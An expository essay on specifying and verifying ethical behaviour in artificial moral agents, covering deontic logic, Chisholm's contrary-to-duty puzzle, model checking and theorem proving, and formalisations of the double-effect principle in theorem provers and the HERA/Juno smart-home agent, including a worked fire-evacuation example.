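# Specifying, verifying and evaluating ethical behaviour in artificial moral agents

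## Artificial moral agents and what it means to verify one

An artificial moral agent is a software agent or robot whose designers intend its choices to meet ethical standards. The term does not imply that the agent is conscious or responsible for what it does. For example, a floor-cleaning robot may be moving along a landing at the top of a staircase when a toddler steps into its path, and its program must choose whether to carry on, stop or back away. *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) discusses such a robot, along with a car that could avoid a serious accident by breaking a traffic rule. Although the cleaner's problem looks like ordinary product safety and the car's looks more like a moral problem, both machines must act when there is nobody to ask, and people would like some assurance beforehand that the action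 will be acceptable.

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build artificial moral agents, and some of its researchers try to verify them by mathematical proof. They write an ethical requirement in a formal language and an exact description of the agent, then use a computer to check that the description satisfies the requirement. Most of this work concerns robots and agents that follow explicit symbols and rules. But most of today's capable agents run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on text, and nobody wrote their behaviour down as rules.

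### Which machines count

Many machines have moral consequences without doing any moral reasoning. The field still uses the philosopher James Moor's classification of ethical agents, which his *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) illustrates with examples. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. Examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually as safety or security features. For example, a cash machine pays out the right amount, and a cockpit device warns the pilot that the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent can identify the ethically relevant information in many kinds of situation, apply general principles to it,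 and work out a resolution when the principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will; the standard example is a normal adult human.

Moor recommended explicit agents as the target because machines might never become full agents and implicit agents would leave too much undone. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, give a more practical reason. Machines now work in surroundings so changeable that designers cannot settle in advance the right action for every situation, so the machine has to do some of the ethical reasoning while it runs. Dennis and Fisher also define a full moral agent differently from Moor, as one that can decide its own criteria of right and wrong. An explicit agent cannot do this, so its developers or deployers have to make sure that its reasoning is ethical, and for that they need a way to verify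 it.

The line between implicit and explicit agents is less clear than the examples suggest. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, conceded that it may sometimes be a matter of degree. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues object that Moor's distinction depends on how a machine reasons internally, which a regulator often cannot find out when the software is complex and opaque. They propose an external test, under which an agent is explicitly ethical in a given choice if the best predictive theory of its behaviour identifies some options as ethical and nobody can guarantee that the agent will always take one of them. A floor cleaner that comes with a proof that it never pushes toddlers downstairs would then be an implicit agent. If it did push one, that would be a product defect, like a toaster electrocuting its user.

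Under this definition, a fully verified explicit agent is nearly a contradiction. Dennis, Fisher and two co-workers built and verified an ethical agent, and Dyrkolbotn and colleagues do classify it as implicit. Awkwardly, an agent could lose its explicit status because somebody came to understand it better, even if the agent itself had not changed. It seems better to follow Dennis and Fisher and call an agent explicit if it represents right and wrong and reasons about them when choosing, however predictable it is. The objection still partly holds under their definition, because designers cannot promise that a given outcome will never occur in an open environment, where nobody can list every possible situation. They can at most promise that the agent will always take certain considerations into account.

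### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

A top-down design starts from an ethical theory or a set of principles and turns it into a procedure that a program can apply to each decision. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns ethical behaviour from data. A hybrid design learns some of the inputs to a top-down procedure, such as how good or bad various outcomes are. The makers of the floor cleaner could write a rule that a child's safety outranks a clean floor. They could instead train the robot on thousands of recorded encounters that people had marked as acceptable or unacceptable. Or the robot could learn from the recordings how likely each movement is to hurt someone, then apply the written rule to those estimates.

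Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), in *Artificial morality*, observed that these strategies call for different criteria of success. The strategies also differ in how far the result can be verified. For top-down systems, researchers can use long-established methods of proving properties of programs. The same methods work for a hybrid that learns explicit rules, once it has learned them. A purely bottom-up system yields probabilistic results that rest on strong assumptions, and Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that formally verifying one may not be possible at present, which leaves testing. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of about thirty specialists, describes the choice as a compromise, because symbolic systems are often more transparent and easier to verify, while machine-learned ones typically scale better.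 The workshop's case studies show where formal methods have been applied, and include a robotic arm that grasps space debris, a drone that inspects mines, an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and a robot butler. Language models are very large bottom-up systems, so they belong to the group for which proof is hardest.

### A logic of obligation

A top-down designer needs a notation for ethical requirements, and ordinary logic does not provide one. "The robot stops" is false if the robot keeps moving, but "the robot ought to stop" may be true all the same. Deontic logic handles sentences of this second sort. The philosopher G. H. von Wright established it as a branch of symbolic logic in 1951, and its usual operators are these:

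- O*p*: it is obligatory that *p*.
- P*p*: it is permitted that *p*, which means the same as ¬O¬*p* (there is no obligation that not-*p*).
- F*p*: it is forbidden that *p*, which means the same as O¬*p*.

The benchmark system is Standard Deontic Logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents it as ordinary propositional logic with two added axioms and a rule. Under the first axiom, if an implication and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent: if O(*p* → *q*) and O*p*, then O*q*. The second rules out conflicting obligations: if O*p*, then ¬O¬*p*. The rule makes every logical truth obligatory, which is more a technical convenience than a moral claim.

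The operators are defined using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Some of these worlds are acceptable (often called "ideal") from the standpoint of our own, meaning that everything obligatory here is the case there. O*p* is true if *p* holds in all the acceptable worlds, P*p* if *p* holds in at least one, and F*p* if *p* holds in none. The semantics requires that there always be at least one acceptable world, and the axiom against conflicts follows from this. If O*p* and O¬*p* were both true, *p* and not-*p* would both hold in every acceptable world, so at least one world would contain a contradiction. Our own world need not be acceptable, so O*p* can be true while *p* is false. This is as it should be, because, as *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) points out, norms differ from other constraints precisely in that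 agents can violate them.

Obligations sometimes seem to conflict, as when someone makes incompatible promises to two friends. In Standard Deontic Logic that situation is inconsistent. Removing the axiom that rules out conflicts doesn't help, because the rest of the system then makes everything obligatory as soon as one conflict appears. A common defence is that the logic describes only what one ought to do all things considered. For example, a parent with a lunch appointment and a choking child is obliged only to get the child to hospital, because the emergency overrides the appointment. This defence is reasonable, but it means that the obligations must be weighed before the logic applies, and in a machine some other part of the program has to do that.

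### Chisholm's puzzle

Standard Deontic Logic has a worse difficulty with contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once another obligation has been broken. For example, a cleaning robot must not knock a child over, but if it does, it must stop and call for help. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed how much trouble such obligations cause. Let *g* stand for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and *t* for "Jones tells them he is coming".

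1. Jones ought to go: O*g*.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them: O(*g* → *t*).
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them: ¬*g* → O¬*t*.
4. He does not go: ¬*g*.

The four English sentences describe a possible situation, and none of them follows from the others, but the formulas are inconsistent. Jones ought to go, and ought to tell if he goes, so the first axiom gives O*t*. He does not go, so sentence 3 gives O¬*t*. The axiom against conflicts does not allow both.

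Rewriting the conditionals to match each other does not help, because it makes one of them redundant. If sentence 3 becomes O(¬*g* → ¬*t*), to match sentence 2, it follows from O*g* alone. If sentence 2 becomes *g* → O*t*, to match sentence 3, it follows from the fact that Jones stays at home. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* uses a parallel case about a broken promise to show that giving up the axiom against conflicts does not help much either. One can still derive both that the promiser ought to apologise and that they ought not to, though the story contains no such dilemma. One can also derive that they ought both to keep the promise and to apologise for not keeping it.

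Logicians concluded that "if B, then A is obligatory" needs its own operator, O(A|B). On an early and influential reading, O(A|B) is true when A holds in all the best of the worlds where B holds. This resolves the contradiction in Jones's case if going and telling is ranked best, staying at home in silence second, and the other two combinations lower. Jones then goes in the best world overall, tells in the best world where he goes, and keeps quiet in the best world where he stays, all of which is compatible with his actually staying. The sentences are also independent. For example, swapping the ranks of the two worlds where he stays at home makes only sentence 3 false.

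Logicians still disagree about what Jones ought to do. Some accept factual detachment, the rule that B and O(A|B) together yield OA, so Jones, who is not going, ought to keep quiet. Others accept deontic detachment, the rule that OB and O(A|B) together yield OA, so Jones ought to tell, because he still ought to go. Accepting both rules without restriction brings the contradiction back. An example from James Forrester counts against unrestricted factual detachment. If Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. If he will in fact kill her, the rule implies that he ought to kill her gently, although he could still leave her alone. Opponents of factual detachment therefore often allow it only when B is settled and nobody can prevent it any longer. This restriction looks right for a machine too. The robot should call for help once it has knocked the child over, but a forecast of the collision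 should not release it from the duty to avoid it.

Contrary-to-duty obligations are easy to confuse with exceptions. Hatschka and colleagues give the example of cottage regulations: there must be no fence; if there is a fence, it must be white; if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. The seaside clause is an exception because it lifts the ban for those cottages. The paint clause is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies once the ban has been broken, so an inland owner who puts up a white fence still breaks the rule, though less badly than with a fence of another colour. A programmer who codes the paint clause as an exception will produce an agent that treats white fences as permitted.

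### Can one norm follow from another?

All this presupposes that norms can stand in logical relations. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen gave a reason to doubt this in the 1930s, in a passage that *Why there was no success in resolving Jörgensen's Dilemma* (Karpov, 2013) reproduces. By the usual definition, only sentences that can be true or false can serve as premises or conclusions, and commands are neither true nor false. Yet "You should keep this promise" seems to follow from "Keep your promises" and "This is one of your promises." *Embedding Ethics Into Artificial Intelligence* (Peterson, 2024) restates the difficulty for ethical statements in general, arguing that they express how things should be and so cannot be true by matching how things are. Someone who believes in moral facts would dispute that inference.

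The usual reply separates a norm from a normative proposition. When a traffic authority declares "You may park here for one hour", it creates a permission. A passer-by who says the same words to a driver reports that permission, and her report is true or false. Deontic logic can then deal only with reports. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this still leaves unexplained how a body of norms comes to require anything. If it requires *p* and also requires *q*, does it require both together? Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, instead does without truth values for norms. It treats a conditional norm as a pair made up of a condition and a result. Given a set of facts, it outputs as obligations the results of the norms whose conditions those facts meet. However, these outputs are hard to combine with statements about what agents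 believe or can bring about.

The distinction between norms and reports is probably enough for verifying machines. When the cleaner's program derives "O(stop)", the derivation shows that the robot's rules require it to stop, but not that the rules are good. Peterson makes a similar point about the word "ethical". People who call a machine's choice ethical mean, knowingly or not, that it conforms to some theory, principle or value. Since there are many of these, conformity gives nobody a conclusive reason to accept the choice.

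### Proving something about a small robot

A formal specification is a requirement in a language with exact mathematical meaning. For the cleaner, take the requirement "the robot is never moving while a child is near". Two yes-or-no facts matter, so a model of the robot and its surroundings has four states:

- A: moving, no child near.
- B: stopped, no child near.
- C: stopped, child near.
- D: moving, child near.

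The robot starts in A. Its program stops it as soon as a child is near and makes it wait one step after the child leaves before moving again. So A leads back to A, or to C if a child arrives. C leads back to C while the child stays, and to B when the child leaves. B leads to A, or to C if the child returns. The specification requires that no execution ever enters D.

Model checking settles this by exhaustive search. The checker starts at A, lists every state that can come next, then every state that can follow those, and stops when it finds no new ones. Here it finds A, B and C, with six transitions among them and none into D. Every execution, however long, is a path through these three states, so the result covers every execution, whereas a test covers only the runs that somebody tried. Suppose a programmer adds a rule that sends the robot to its charger when the battery is low. C then has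 a transition to D, and the checker returns the path A, C, D as a counterexample. In this path, a child arrives, the robot stops, the battery runs down, and the robot drives off with the child still beside it. The method's weakness is that the number of possible states grows quickly. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles it, and thirty such facts give more than a billion states.

Theorem proving derives the property from axioms instead. Two axioms are enough for the original program: at the start no child is near, and at every later step, if a child is near, the robot is not moving. The requirement holds at the start by the first axiom and at each later step by the second, so it always holds. Once the charger rule is added, the second axiom no longer describes the program, so the proof no longer applies. Such a proof does not check states one by one, so it can cover infinitely many of them,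 for instance when distance and speed vary continuously. But theorem proving often needs a person to guide it, and a failed attempt does not by itself produce a counterexample. In Dennis and Fisher's notation, a theorem prover establishes ⊢ ψ ⇒ φ, that a logical description ψ of the system implies the property φ, and a model checker establishes M ⊨ φ, that φ holds in the model M.

### Verification and validation

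Both methods verify the robot by showing that it meets its specification. Validation checks whether the specification captures what people wanted, and the cleaning robot's specification does less well on this test. A robot that halts at the top of a staircase could trip a toddler, and one that never leaves its charger cleans nothing. Checking against the specification would reveal neither fault, because both robots meet it.

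To address this gap, Dennis and Fisher recommend checking the agent against particular scenarios in which people agree on the right action, rather than relying on users and other stakeholders to read and approve the rules. In their own work, they gave a smart-home agent a plausible set of ethical rules and found that it would not evacuate a burning house in the dark. A model checker can test many variations of a scenario, so verification tools can help with validation. They help least with dilemmas on which people disagree, because there is no agreed answer to check for.

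Even if everyone endorses the specification, the proof still depends on a model of the world. The four-state model assumes that the robot stops instantly and that no child arrives halfway through a step. Farrell and colleagues list unpredictable physical environments and black-box components among the main difficulties in verifying autonomous systems. In their case study of the debris-grasping arm, some requirements seemed satisfied in simulation, but experiments on a physical testbed then revealed hardware limitations.

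The robot's safety also depends on how it turns perception into symbols. The model treats "child near" as either true or false, but in the robot a camera and a trained classifier set that value. If the classifier mistakes a crouching toddler for a bag of laundry, the program records that no child is near and the robot drives on. The theorem is still correct, because the robot never moves while the symbol "child near" is true. Engineers can measure how often the classifier makes this mistake, but the resulting error rate covers only the conditions they tested, and the proof about the program does not lower it.

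## The principle of double effect in a theorem prover and in a smart home

The principle of double effect sets out when someone may cause harm in the course of doing good. Philosophers usually credit it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if they intend only to save their own life and use no more force than they need. Later Catholic writers turned this into a list of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a version from 1949 by Joseph Mangan, under which an action with a good and a bad effect is permissible if:

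- the action in itself is good or at least morally indifferent;
- the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one;
- the bad effect is not the means of producing the good one;
- there is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

The usual illustration is a runaway trolley heading for five people. Many people think a bystander may switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person, but may not push someone in front of it to stop it. Either action kills one person and saves five, so counting lives is not enough to distinguish them. According to the principle, the death on the side track is a side effect, whereas the pushed person is the means of stopping the trolley. A program that applies double effect therefore has to represent what causes what and what the agent is trying to achieve, as well as how good or bad each outcome is.

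### A hospital governed by proofs

Some of the researchers who later automated the principle first proposed a more general plan. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that robots should perform only actions that a prover can show are permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans, and should perform every relevant obligatory action, apart from ties and conflicts. If the software cannot settle whether an action is permissible, the robot stops and people work out the answer with an interactive prover.

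Their example is an intensive-care unit with two robots. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support, and R2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs an expensive drug. R1 could end the life support to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists, and R2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money. The logic has one operator for "this agent ought to see to it that" and another for "this agent sees to it that". Standard Deontic Logic has neither, because its obligations belong to nobody in particular. There are four candidate ethical codes:

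- J: R1 ought to end the life support.
- J*: R1 ought to end the life support, and R2 ought to delay the drug.
- O: R2 ought not to delay the drug.
- O*: R2 ought not to delay the drug, and R1 ought not to end the life support.

The designers rank the possible outcomes, with continued life support and prompt pain relief at the top, and use the prover to find which codes guarantee that outcome. Only O* does. Code O places no obligation on R1, so it does not rule out R1 ending the life support.

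The proof assumes that the robots meet their stringent obligations, so somebody would still have to show that their programs make them obey O*. The designers also wrote into both O* and the ranking that killing a patient for organs is wrong; the prover does not derive this. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that their two requirements do not cover what a robot should do after a human colleague has broken an obligation, which is the kind of case behind Chisholm's puzzle. They also acknowledge that the method cannot be used if people cannot formulate an ethical code, and they advise against deploying robots in life-or-death situations where people cannot do so.

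These codes list each action separately. A robot that may face actions nobody listed needs a more general principle, and double effect is a candidate because its verdict depends on an action's causes, effects and purposes.

### A logic for beliefs and intentions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, expressed the principle in a logic called the deontic cognitive event calculus. They chose double effect partly because experiments had found that people, whatever their background, judge moral dilemmas in line with it. But they also cite a study in which people judged robots differently from humans in such dilemmas, so the principle may fit judgements about robots less well.

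The base of the calculus is a theory of events. It records fluents, which are facts that can change over time, such as the trolley's position or whether someone is dead. Actions initiate some fluents and terminate others. To this the calculus adds operators that take an agent *a* and a time *t*:

- B(*a*, *t*, φ): the agent believes that φ.
- I(*a*, *t*, φ): the agent intends that φ.
- O(*a*, *t*, φ, χ): the agent ought to bring about χ, given φ.

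The logic also has operators for knowledge, desire, perception and communication. The obligation operator includes a condition, like the conditional obligations that logicians introduced in response to Chisholm, which prevents the usual contradictions. The operators are defined by rules of inference rather than possible worlds. For example, if an agent believes that φ holds, believes that it ought to bring about χ given φ, and really ought to do so, the prover can conclude that the agent intends χ.

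Beliefs and knowledge need special handling in a prover. Suppose an agent knows that the killer is the owner of the knife. Moe owns the knife, but the agent does not know this. Ordinary first-order logic lets one replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" anywhere, so it would follow that the agent knows Moe is the killer. The group's prover, ShadowProver, prevents such substitutions. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) describes how it works. ShadowProver replaces each formula about beliefs or obligations with a single opaque symbol and passes the result to a first-order prover. If that prover finds no proof, ShadowProver derives more formulas using the rules for operators such as belief and obligation, then tries again. It stops when it can derive nothing new. In 2019 the group had not yet proved that this procedure derives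 everything that follows from the premises and nothing else.

In the formal version of double effect, Γ stands for everything in the agent's background knowledge, and μ(*f*, *y*) for the utility of fluent *f* at time *y*. An action at time *t* complies, up to a time horizon H, if it meets these clauses:

- F1: Γ does not prove that the action is forbidden.
- F2: the action's net utility is greater than a positive threshold γ. For each moment *y* from *t* + 1 to H, one adds μ(*f*, *y*) for every fluent that the action initiates and subtracts it for every fluent that the action terminates.
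- F3a: Γ proves that the agent intends at least one good effect, and F2 still holds when the other good effects are left out.
- F3b: Γ does not prove that the agent intends any bad effect.
- F4: Γ proves that no bad effect is a means to a good one.

The informal version also requires that the agent would rather not have had to act. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left this condition out of the formal version because it calls for difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different.

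F1 and F3b are lenient because they require only that there be no proof. If the designers forget to record a prohibition or an intention, the action satisfies them. A prover that finds no proof also has not always shown that none exists, because no procedure can decide every question of provability in first-order logic. The printed formula for F1 seems to contain an extra negation sign. As written, it requires that Γ not prove that the action is allowed, which is nearly the opposite of the English description.

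For F4, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord test whether the bad effect is a means to the good one. They list the objects involved in the bad effect, delete every formula in Γ that mentions them, and check whether the good effect still comes about. If it does not, the bad effect was a means to it. For example, throwing a stone at a window is a means to breaking it, because without the stone the window stays whole. They concede that the test becomes less intuitive when the two effects share an object, as in "hitting the window with a bat", where one has to delete the window as well.

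### Simulating the trolley

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the clauses on two trolley cases with fewer people than usual. In both, two people stand on the main track, at positions 4 and 5. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the second, the agent can push the third person onto the main track at position 3, which stops the trolley and kills that person. Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and the threshold γ is 0.5.

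Both actions pass F1 and F3. They also pass F2, because one death instead of two is a net gain of 1 for each moment after the deaths would have occurred. Their results differ when the third person is removed from the scenario. Switching the trolley takes it off the main track whether or not anyone stands on the side track, so the two people survive and the third person's death is a side effect. But if there is nobody to push, the trolley kills the two people, so the push fails F4.

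The two cases needed 39 and 38 formulas. Simulating the events took about 0.6 seconds in each case when the agent did nothing, 1.1 seconds when it switched the trolley and 0.8 seconds when it pushed. Checking F1 and F3 took 0.57 seconds for both cases together, and F4 took 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 for the push. These times are short, but the worlds are very small, and judging longer plans can take far more computation. The agent was also given an explicit obligation to save the two people, and the prover derived its intention from that. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would have liked to derive the obligation from more basic premises, but point out that experimenters also tell their human subjects whom to save.

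Some philosophers find the ban on harmful means too strict. Suppose the side track loops back to the main line, so that the trolley would kill the larger group if the body of the person on the loop did not stop it. Many people still think switching is permissible, although that person is now the means of saving the group. Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect allows a harm that serves as a means as long as the agent does not intend it. In the formal version, this means keeping F3b and dropping F4. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord list triple effect among "increasingly stronger versions" of the principle, but it is a weaker constraint on a robot because it forbids less than double effect does. Neither of their two simulations includes a looping track.

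Govindarajulu and colleagues describe a later version with an exception for self-sacrifice, which lets an agent use harm as a means if it knows that the harm falls only on itself. The standard case is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect others. Defenders of the traditional principle say that he merely foresees his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as hard to believe, since he uses his body to absorb the blast, and an explicit exception seems more honest. The later version also requires only that the agent *believe* that the action is not forbidden and does enough good. A robot that wrongly believed a ward was empty could therefore cut off the ward's power and still comply.

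### Building a compliant agent or checking an existing one

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest two uses for their clauses. Engineers could build an agent on the calculus from the start, or they could add a layer that checks an agent built another way, such as a planner or a neural network. Checking requires access to the agent's prohibitions and intentions, because its behaviour and utilities do not reveal enough. For example, two self-driving cars might have the same utilities and options, and each must hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can, so only the other complies with the principle.

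Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think that intentions cannot be worked out from utilities, because most people would greatly value winning a million dollars, but few intend to, knowing it is out of reach. A planning program is easier to check because its designers give it an explicit goal. Even for such a program, the proposed definition of a means looks too broad, because it counts any fact that one step requires as a means to any effect that a later step adds, even if the two are unconnected. A system that only maximises a reward would need more changes, such as explicit goals and a division of its states into separate good and bad features.

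This method cannot check a black box, which takes in observations and puts out actions. One could ask the system to state its intentions, but the check would then rely on the statement being truthful. This is a serious limitation today, because a language model readily produces reasons for its actions, and nobody can yet reliably read its intentions from its internal workings.

### Double effect as a causal diagram

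Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, avoid much of this machinery by having an engineer write down the causes, intentions and utilities for each situation. HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a software library that judges the same situation by several ethical principles, so that a robot can hesitate or ask a person when they disagree. Its treatment of double effect builds on *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas*, a 2016 paper by Martin Mose Bentzen that reduces the question of permissibility to whether a certain formula is true. Juno is a later re-implementation of HERA inside a framework for programming agents and model checking them. As Dennis and Fisher present it, a model for double effect is a tuple ⟨A, B, C, F, I, u, W⟩:

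- A is the set of available actions.
- B is the set of background facts, such as whether there is a fire.
- C is the set of possible consequences.
- F is the set of mechanisms, with one rule for each consequence stating when it occurs. The rules may not run in a circle.
- I pairs each action with its intended consequences.
- u gives each action, fact and consequence a utility.
- W is the set of options, each of which says which action the agent takes against the same background.

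Causation here means "but-for" causation. In a given option, *x* causes *y* if both hold and *y* would not have held but for *x*. To test whether one consequence causes another, the program removes the first one's mechanism, sets it to false and recalculates everything that depends on it. An action is then permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. The action's own utility is at least 0.
2. Every intended consequence has a utility of at least 0.
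3. At least one intended consequence has a utility above 0.
4. No consequence with negative utility causes one with positive utility.
5. The utilities of the consequences add up to more than 0.

Lindner and colleagues apply these conditions to a care robot that wants an elderly man, Mr Smith, to exercise. It tells him falsely that it will go to the junkyard if he does not. The lie gives him a false belief (−1), the belief motivates him, he exercises, and he becomes healthy (+5). Health is the only consequence the robot intends, and the total is 4, so the lie meets every condition except the fourth. It fails the fourth because he would not have become healthy without the false belief, so the program forbids the lie.

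The but-for test does less well in another of their cases, in which a boat is sinking under too much weight and the crew can save three people by throwing the heaviest person overboard. HERA permits this. The heaviest person would have drowned anyway, so throwing them overboard is not a but-for cause of their death. The death is not a means to the rescue either, because the loss of weight keeps the boat afloat. Critics of double effect call this the problem of closeness, because one can nearly always describe the useful part of an action in a way that narrowly excludes the harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's deletion test is less vulnerable to this problem because it removes the person and not only the death.

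Under another traditional version of the principle, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent who can achieve the good effect without the bad one should do so. Neither HERA's conditions nor Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's clauses compare an action with its alternatives in this way. If a robot switched the trolley and killed one person while a working brake was within reach, both programs would classify the action as permissible.

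Intentions are also difficult to specify. In experiments by Joshua Knobe, people were more likely to call a result intentional if they disapproved of it. Suppose someone diverts a trolley to spare a rare wildflower and kills a workman. Many people would say the killing was intentional, though they might call the same death a side effect if the diversion had saved five people. An engineer who writes the list I by hand may have the same tendency, and the program's output would then repeat the engineer's own moral judgement.

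### The house that would not evacuate

The fire example shows how such a model can go wrong even when each entry looks sensible. It is night, the house is on fire, and an agent controls the lights and can try to evacuate the residents. Dennis and Fisher give these mechanisms:

- lights on := turn lights on
- people can see := lights on ∨ daylight
- people leave house := evacuation attempt ∧ people can see
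- people are safe := people leave house ∨ ¬danger in house

"Lights on" has a utility of −1 because lights use resources, and "people are safe" has a utility of +10. Any utility not listed is taken as 0. The fire makes "danger in house" true. The intended consequence of turning on the lights is that they are on, and the intended consequence of the evacuation attempt is that people leave.

The agent can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. Doing both is plainly right, and a utilitarian agent would choose it because it scores 9 and no other option scores above 0. One can apply double effect by treating the joint plan as a single action with the intentions of both parts.

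Condition 1 is met because the action's own utility is 0. Condition 2 fails because "lights on" is an intended consequence with a utility of −1. Condition 3 also fails, because the only other intended consequence, that people leave the house, has a utility of 0, and their safety is not among the intended consequences in the model. Condition 4 fails because "lights on" is a but-for cause of safety, which makes a negative consequence the means to a positive one. If "lights on" were false, nobody could see, so nobody would leave, and since the danger would remain, nobody would be safe. Condition 5 is met because the total utility is 9.

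Dennis and Fisher attribute the refusal to condition 4 alone, but the model as printed also fails conditions 2 and 3. Their formula for condition 2 also requires an intended consequence to have a utility above 0, whereas their own wording and HERA's original require only that the utility not be negative. Under the formula, even the intention that people leave the house would fail.

The remaining three options all fail condition 5. Evacuating in the dark gets nobody out and totals 0, turning on the lights without evacuating totals −1, and doing neither totals 0. When no option is permissible, as here, a Juno agent does nothing by default. The program does not apply the test to this default, although doing nothing failed it. HERA's own analysis has a similar gap, because it models refraining as an action that never directly causes harm and marks double effect as not applicable to refraining.

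Condition 4 would forbid the plan even if the lights cost only a thousandth of a unit, and it would forbid anyone to turn on a lamp to read if reading had any positive utility. *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018) found the same strictness in a milder case. A house could turn on a video game to keep a child quiet, but playing was somewhat bad for the child, so double effect only allowed the house to leave the game off. The traditional principle deals mainly with grave harms such as death, and it would be odd to apply it to an electricity bill. Even with serious harms, ordinary morality allows more than condition 4 does, since a surgeon may amputate a limb to save a life.

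### Testing the repair

Juno's developers could not agree on how to fix the example. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a further consequence of the lights being on. This adds the mechanism "electricity consumed := lights on" to the model, gives "electricity consumed" a utility of −1 and raises the utility of "lights on" to 0. No other mechanism uses "electricity consumed", so setting it to false changes nothing else, and condition 4 is met. Condition 2 is also met if one reads it as "at least 0".

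The plan still fails condition 3, because nothing that the agent intends has a positive utility. The engineer must also list people's safety as an intended consequence of the evacuation, or give their leaving the house a positive utility. The joint plan then passes:

| Condition | Model as printed | Cost moved to electricity | Cost moved and safety intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Action not bad in itself | met (0) | met (0) | met (0) |
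| 2. No bad effect intended | not met (lights on, −1) | met | met |
| 3. Some good effect intended | not met | not met | met (safety, +10) |
| 4. No bad means to a good effect | not met | met | met |
| 5. Positive total | met (9) | met (9) | met (9) |

Other reasonable entries could undo this. Dennis and Fisher's condition 5 adds up every consequence that holds, whereas HERA's counts only those the action causes. If "danger in house" had a utility of −20, Dennis and Fisher's total would drop to −11, and the agent would again refuse to evacuate, because of a fire it did not start. The order of the causes is also open to dispute. A bulb shines because it consumes electricity, and writing the mechanisms in that order would again make the consumption a means.

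A more worrying problem is that the same repair would permit the robot's lie. If an engineer gives Mr Smith's false belief a utility of 0 and adds "autonomy violated := false belief" with a utility of −1, the lie meets all five conditions, because nothing depends on the violation and so it is not a means to his health. The two models have the same structure, so the formalism gives no reason why an engineer may move the negative utility in one and not in the other. The engineer has to judge that a false belief is bad in itself while a lit lamp is not. That seems right, but it is a moral judgement made outside the program. It might be better to leave the utilities as they are and apply conditions 2 and 4 only to grave harms. Those conditions would then not apply to the lamp, and the engineers would have to say openly whether deceiving an old man is a grave harm.

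The problem would remain even if the robot learned its values. Lindner and colleagues extend HERA to a robot that is unsure whether baking a cake and killing three people are each good or bad. The robot begins with four equally likely models, one for each combination, and updates their probabilities when it sees people praise or condemn something. After one person praises a cake and another condemns a killing, its confidence that double effect permits the action rises from 0.5 to 0.8 for baking and falls from 0.5 to 0.2 for killing. This learning changes only the utilities. The engineer still writes the mechanisms, and the result in the fire example depended on whether the cost came before or after the light in the causal chain.

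Juno's developers had already attached the negative utility to electricity in an earlier model. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) gave "electricity consumed" a utility of −1 and "safe" a utility of 50. The developers had also noticed that users found it hard to state the goals of each action. Their program therefore starts from a list of goals for the whole system, such as safety, and treats any of these that an action causes as a goal of that action. If one used the same method to fill in the intentions for double effect, safety would count as intended and "lights on" would not, so conditions 2 and 3 would both be met.

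In that study, a model checker proved □(B(fire) ⇒ ◇D(evacuate)), which means that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. The result covered a utilitarian agent and one that follows a Kantian rule against using people merely as means, but no double-effect agent. The formula sets no deadline, and D records only that the agent attempted the action, so a house that told everyone to leave in total darkness would still satisfy it.

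### Why approval by stakeholders is not enough

Dennis and Fisher use the fire example to argue against a common claim about explicit, top-down ethics. The claim is that the people affected can read and approve the system's rules and priorities, so the system is correct by construction and needs no further verification.

Most people shown the entries for the smart home would probably approve them, because lights use up resources, safety matters more, and people need to see in order to leave. The refusal appears only when one combines these entries with the rule about means and follows the chain of causes from the switch to the street. Juno's developers missed it because they had not fully grasped what the conditions implied. Translating the mechanisms into plain English would have made them easier to approve without making this consequence easier to see.

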